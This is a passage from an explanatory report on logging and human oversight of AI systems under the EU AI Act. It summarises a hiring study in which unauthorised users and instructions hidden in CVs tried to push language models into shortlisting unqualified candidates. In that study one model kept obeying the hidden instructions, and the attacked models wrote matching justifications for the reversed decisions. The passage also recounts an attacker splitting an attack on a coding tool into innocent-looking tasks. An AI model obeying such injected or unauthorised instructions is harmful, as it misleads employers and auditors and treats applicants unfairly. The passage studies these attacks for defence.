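| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Approval, override and stopping | AI systems in general |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Filters, and the response to attacks | AI systems in general |
| 45 CFR 164.312(b) | Audit events and their review | Computers that hold health data |
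| 17 CFR 240.15c3-5 | Checks on single orders and on running totals | Brokers' access to exchanges |
| 17 CFR 240.17a-3 and 17a-4 | Decision records and protected storage | Brokers' records |

### A hiring system with its rules in the prompt

Employment is one of the fields in Annex III, so in the EU a system that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested a design for such a system in November 2026. They wrote 210 synthetic CVs for 14 jobs in India and had four open-weight language models assess them. The study measured how well the models judged qualifications and tested whether people could change a decision without permission.

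In this design, a component called a governance layer assembles the text that the model reads. It combines the user's request and the CV with the hiring rule, the user's identity as verified by the application, and a list of what each user may do. It can also replace each space in the request with a symbol, which helps the model distinguish the request from the employer's instructions.

The main test used 56 of the CVs. A user without authority told the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate:

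| What the prompt contained | Unauthorised requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| The hiring rule alone | about 65% |
| Also a ban on all changes, or a list of who may make them | 6% |
| The ban or the list, with the request marked | about 1% |

A total ban worked about as well against the unauthorised user as a list of permissions did, but it would also stop a personnel manager from making a legitimate exception. With both the list and the marking, three of the four models carried out every authorised request. It was right to test both authorised and unauthorised requests, because a system that refused everyone would have scored perfectly against attackers.

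Instructions hidden in the CV were harder to control. Roy and colleagues report that their protections cut how often models followed them from about 96% to below 6%, but this cannot be true of every model, because Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow the hidden instructions even when the prompt contained a warning and the whole CV was marked.

This governance layer tells the model who may do what but has no enforcement point to make it comply, so the design is closer to a carefully written system prompt than to the bank's decision point. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the application must still enforce permissions for any action that follows. If separate software checked the user's role before recording an exception, the 1% of unauthorised requests that still got through could change the model's answer but not the shortlist, unless the software misidentified the user. The attackers in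 the study also did not adapt to the defences, so a persistent attacker may succeed more than 1% of the time.

Roy and colleagues' results suggest that auditing such a system from the model's explanations is risky. They compared 2,191 pairs of assessments, one with an attack and one without, where the model's original decision was not the one the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 decisions, and in all 93 the stated justification acquired a new fault. In one example, the model changed a missing qualification from "not met" to "met" and wrote a reason to match. Among the 2,098 decisions that did not change, only 8 justifications acquired a new fault.

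The 100% figure is not very surprising, because a model can hardly give a sound reason for a reversal that neither the CV nor the permissions support. But an auditor who read only the altered assessment would see a decision and a reason that matched. To detect the attack, the auditor would need the CV, the user's request and the user's permissions, all stored separately from the model's answer.

### What an AI laboratory can do after a missed attack

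Companies that develop language models also combine immediate checks with later investigation. Anthropic runs classifiers on requests and investigates patterns across accounts. It needs both because an attacker can split an attack into innocent-looking tasks, as someone did with its coding tool in the attack described earlier.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected the activity in mid-September and investigated it for ten days. During that time, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets, so the investigation could limit further damage but not recover what they had already taken.

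A model developer has fewer ways to intervene than the bank, which can refuse one payment without closing anyone's account. Anthropic does not control the computers that its customers' agents connect to, so it cannot apply the permissions of every organisation that an agent might reach. Its main response to an attacker is to close the account, and a determined attacker can open another. The operator of an application therefore should not count on the model's developer to provide the governance layer.

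### Objections to recording so much

People who pay for these systems object first to cost and delay. The delay is small for an application like the bank's, where the checks and the decision took 200 of 3,500 milliseconds in the earlier example. Staff time is a more serious cost. In the earlier fraud example, with a combined miss rate of 6%, finding the fraud after two days instead of 30 avoided 16.8 fraudulent refunds on average. At 450 euros each, that saves the bank 7,560 euros, so review is worthwhile if it takes less than 189 hours at 40 euros an hour. The objection is valid for the supermarket's recipe chatbot, which has no comparable loss to avoid.

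Extensive recording is also a form of surveillance. People tell a bank's assistant about debts, illness and family disputes, and they may speak less freely if they know the bank keeps everything. The usual reply is that the bank can record decisions without keeping whole conversations, and can mask or hash what it keeps. Article 12 of the AI Act partly supports this reply, since it requires logs of relevant events rather than every word. The Act also requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

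The reply is less convincing for attacks spread over several accounts, because masking identities would remove the information a monitor needs to link the accounts. An operator has to give up some privacy or some detection, and the choice should depend on what an attacker could do. At the bank, linking refunds by receiving account seems easy to justify, but linking every customer's questions about dispute deadlines does not.

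Some operators keep records mainly for show. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It argues that real evidence shows who the reviewer is, what authority they have to decide, what triggers a review, how issues are escalated and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It adds that many mid-sized companies have a retention policy but cannot prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

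Tests can fix this, but more documents will not. If the bank asks an outsider to reconstruct a refused refund, as described earlier, it will quickly learn whether anyone can find the records. It can also count how many flagged cases led to a changed rule, a recovered payment or an apology to a customer. A count of zero over a year would suggest that the bank keeps the records only for appearances. Chaturvedi and colleagues find the same problem in the research literature, where many authors recommend human oversight without stating who reviews, what evidence they use and what power they have to overrule.

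The most serious objection is that a log records what the system produced, not whether it was right. In the hiring study, when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from CVs, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted those CVs less often for only 2 of the 14 jobs. When MiniMax-M3 had to state which qualifications a CV documented, it detected only 26% of the removals. An employer could keep a complete, signed log of those decisions, with no unauthorised change anywhere, and still have rejected or advanced the wrong people.

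Chaturvedi and colleagues add that an organisation cannot explain or correct an error it has no way to detect. They describe two ways to detect errors in a model's answers. One is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ, which needs no outside information but misses an error that the model repeats every time. The other is to check each claim in an answer against a trusted reference. In their example, the reference supports three of the four claims in a medical answer, giving a score of 0.75. This is below the operator's threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a person. They recommend recording why the operator chose that threshold, because the threshold determines which errors anyone will see.

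The bank can apply the same idea to refunds. Its log can prove that the assistant refused a payment under policy version 12, but not that the customer's claim was false. To find out, the bank could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the assistant's answer, and check what the merchant later said about each payment. Staff can do this because the log preserves the facts as they stood when the assistant made its decision. Even careful staff will sometimes be unable to tell, for example, whether a customer really recognised a charge.
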